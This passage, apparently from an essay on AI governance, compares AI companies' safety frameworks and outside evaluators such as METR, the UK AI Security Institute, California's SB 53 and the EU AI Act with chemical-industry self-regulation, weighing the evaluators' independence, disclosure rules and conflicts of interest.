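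Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A framework typically lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions the company promises to take if a model has them. The company sets the thresholds for taking these precautions, does most of the testing and decides whether the model is safe enough to release. It can also change its promises, as Anthropic did with one of its core safety principles when competition grew.

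AI frameworks are fairly close to Responsible Care in its early years, although they concern specific dangers and not just management procedures. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were all founded partly to reduce large-scale AI risks, but may become more profit-driven as the sums involved grow. A large accident would damage a company's reputation, which gives companies some incentive to test carefully. As in the chemical industry, that incentive is probably weaker for harm that outsiders are unlikely to notice or trace to a particular model.

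Outside evaluators could make up for this, depending on who pays them, who gives them access and who controls what they publish. These arrangements vary a good deal in late 2026.

| Check | Who pays | Who controls access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own framework | The company | The company | The company |
| METR | Mostly donors | The company, by agreement | METR, within the terms of the agreement |
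| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | The company, by agreement | The institute, which withholds some findings |
| California's SB 53 | The company prepares the reports | The company decides what to report, within the law | The state, in anonymized summaries |
| EU AI Act | The company and the European Commission | The Commission can demand access | The Commission, subject to confidentiality |

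METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It has less independence over what it publishes. It disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its 2025 report on GPT-5, and said that its other published reports had not required this kind of approval. An evaluator also needs people inside the company who can talk to it freely, and OpenAI's disputed dismissal of the employee who was METR's contact may discourage others from doing so.

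The AI Security Institute doesn't depend on donors, and its government connections give it access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. But it can test companies' unreleased models only if they agree. It can advise a company to delay releasing a model but can't require a delay, so it resembles the nuclear operators' institute but has no regulator to back it up.

Legal duties are stronger on paper. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its published framework. The chemical association never punished its members that severely, but the sum is small for companies of this size, and they still write the frameworks themselves. In the EU, companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them for breaking the rules. It is too early to judge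 how it will use this power.

Even these laws don't require the kind of public disclosure that American chemical plants have to make. King and Lenox could check Responsible Care only because every large plant had to report its emissions under its own name. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is currently one of them. SB 53 keeps individual incident reports out of public records, and the state's anonymized summaries won't show which company had the most incidents. A researcher studying whether companies with stricter frameworks cause less harm would have to rely largely on what the companies choose to reveal.

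Publishing incidents with the names of the companies responsible would probably reduce harm more than another round of voluntary promises, because companies concerned about their image would have a reason to reduce the number of incidents and not just to reassure people about them. Some would also be tempted to hide incidents or classify them as minor, so a reporting requirement would need inspectors who can look for unreported cases, fines large enough to deter companies from hiding them, and legal protection for employees who report them.

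### The costs of outside judges

Outsiders have interests too. Vellucci had built a political career on fighting Harvard, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for city parking. A dispute about dangerous bacteria suited him, however large or small the danger was. The British trade unionists were there to protect laboratory workers, not patients who might benefit from faster research. METR's donors presumably give because they are worried about AI, while the British government, which funds the AI Security Institute, also wants AI companies to invest in the country.

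Evaluators' own interests matter less if they differ from those of the people being judged, because each side can then expose what the other omits. They matter more when an evaluator needs the company's goodwill. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not get early access to the company's next model, and a lenient report helps the company's reputation more than its own assurances would.

Lack of expertise is harder to fix in AI than it was in Cambridge. The review board needed four months to learn about one technique, but the technique then changed slowly enough that the board's rules stayed useful. AI companies release new models every few months, so an evaluator who needed that long to understand each model would always be reporting on an old one. Evaluators therefore recruit people who already know the technology, often from the companies themselves. METR's founder, Beth Barnes,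 used to work at OpenAI. Former insiders know where to look for problems, but they may also share friends, assumptions and a professional reputation with the people they are checking.
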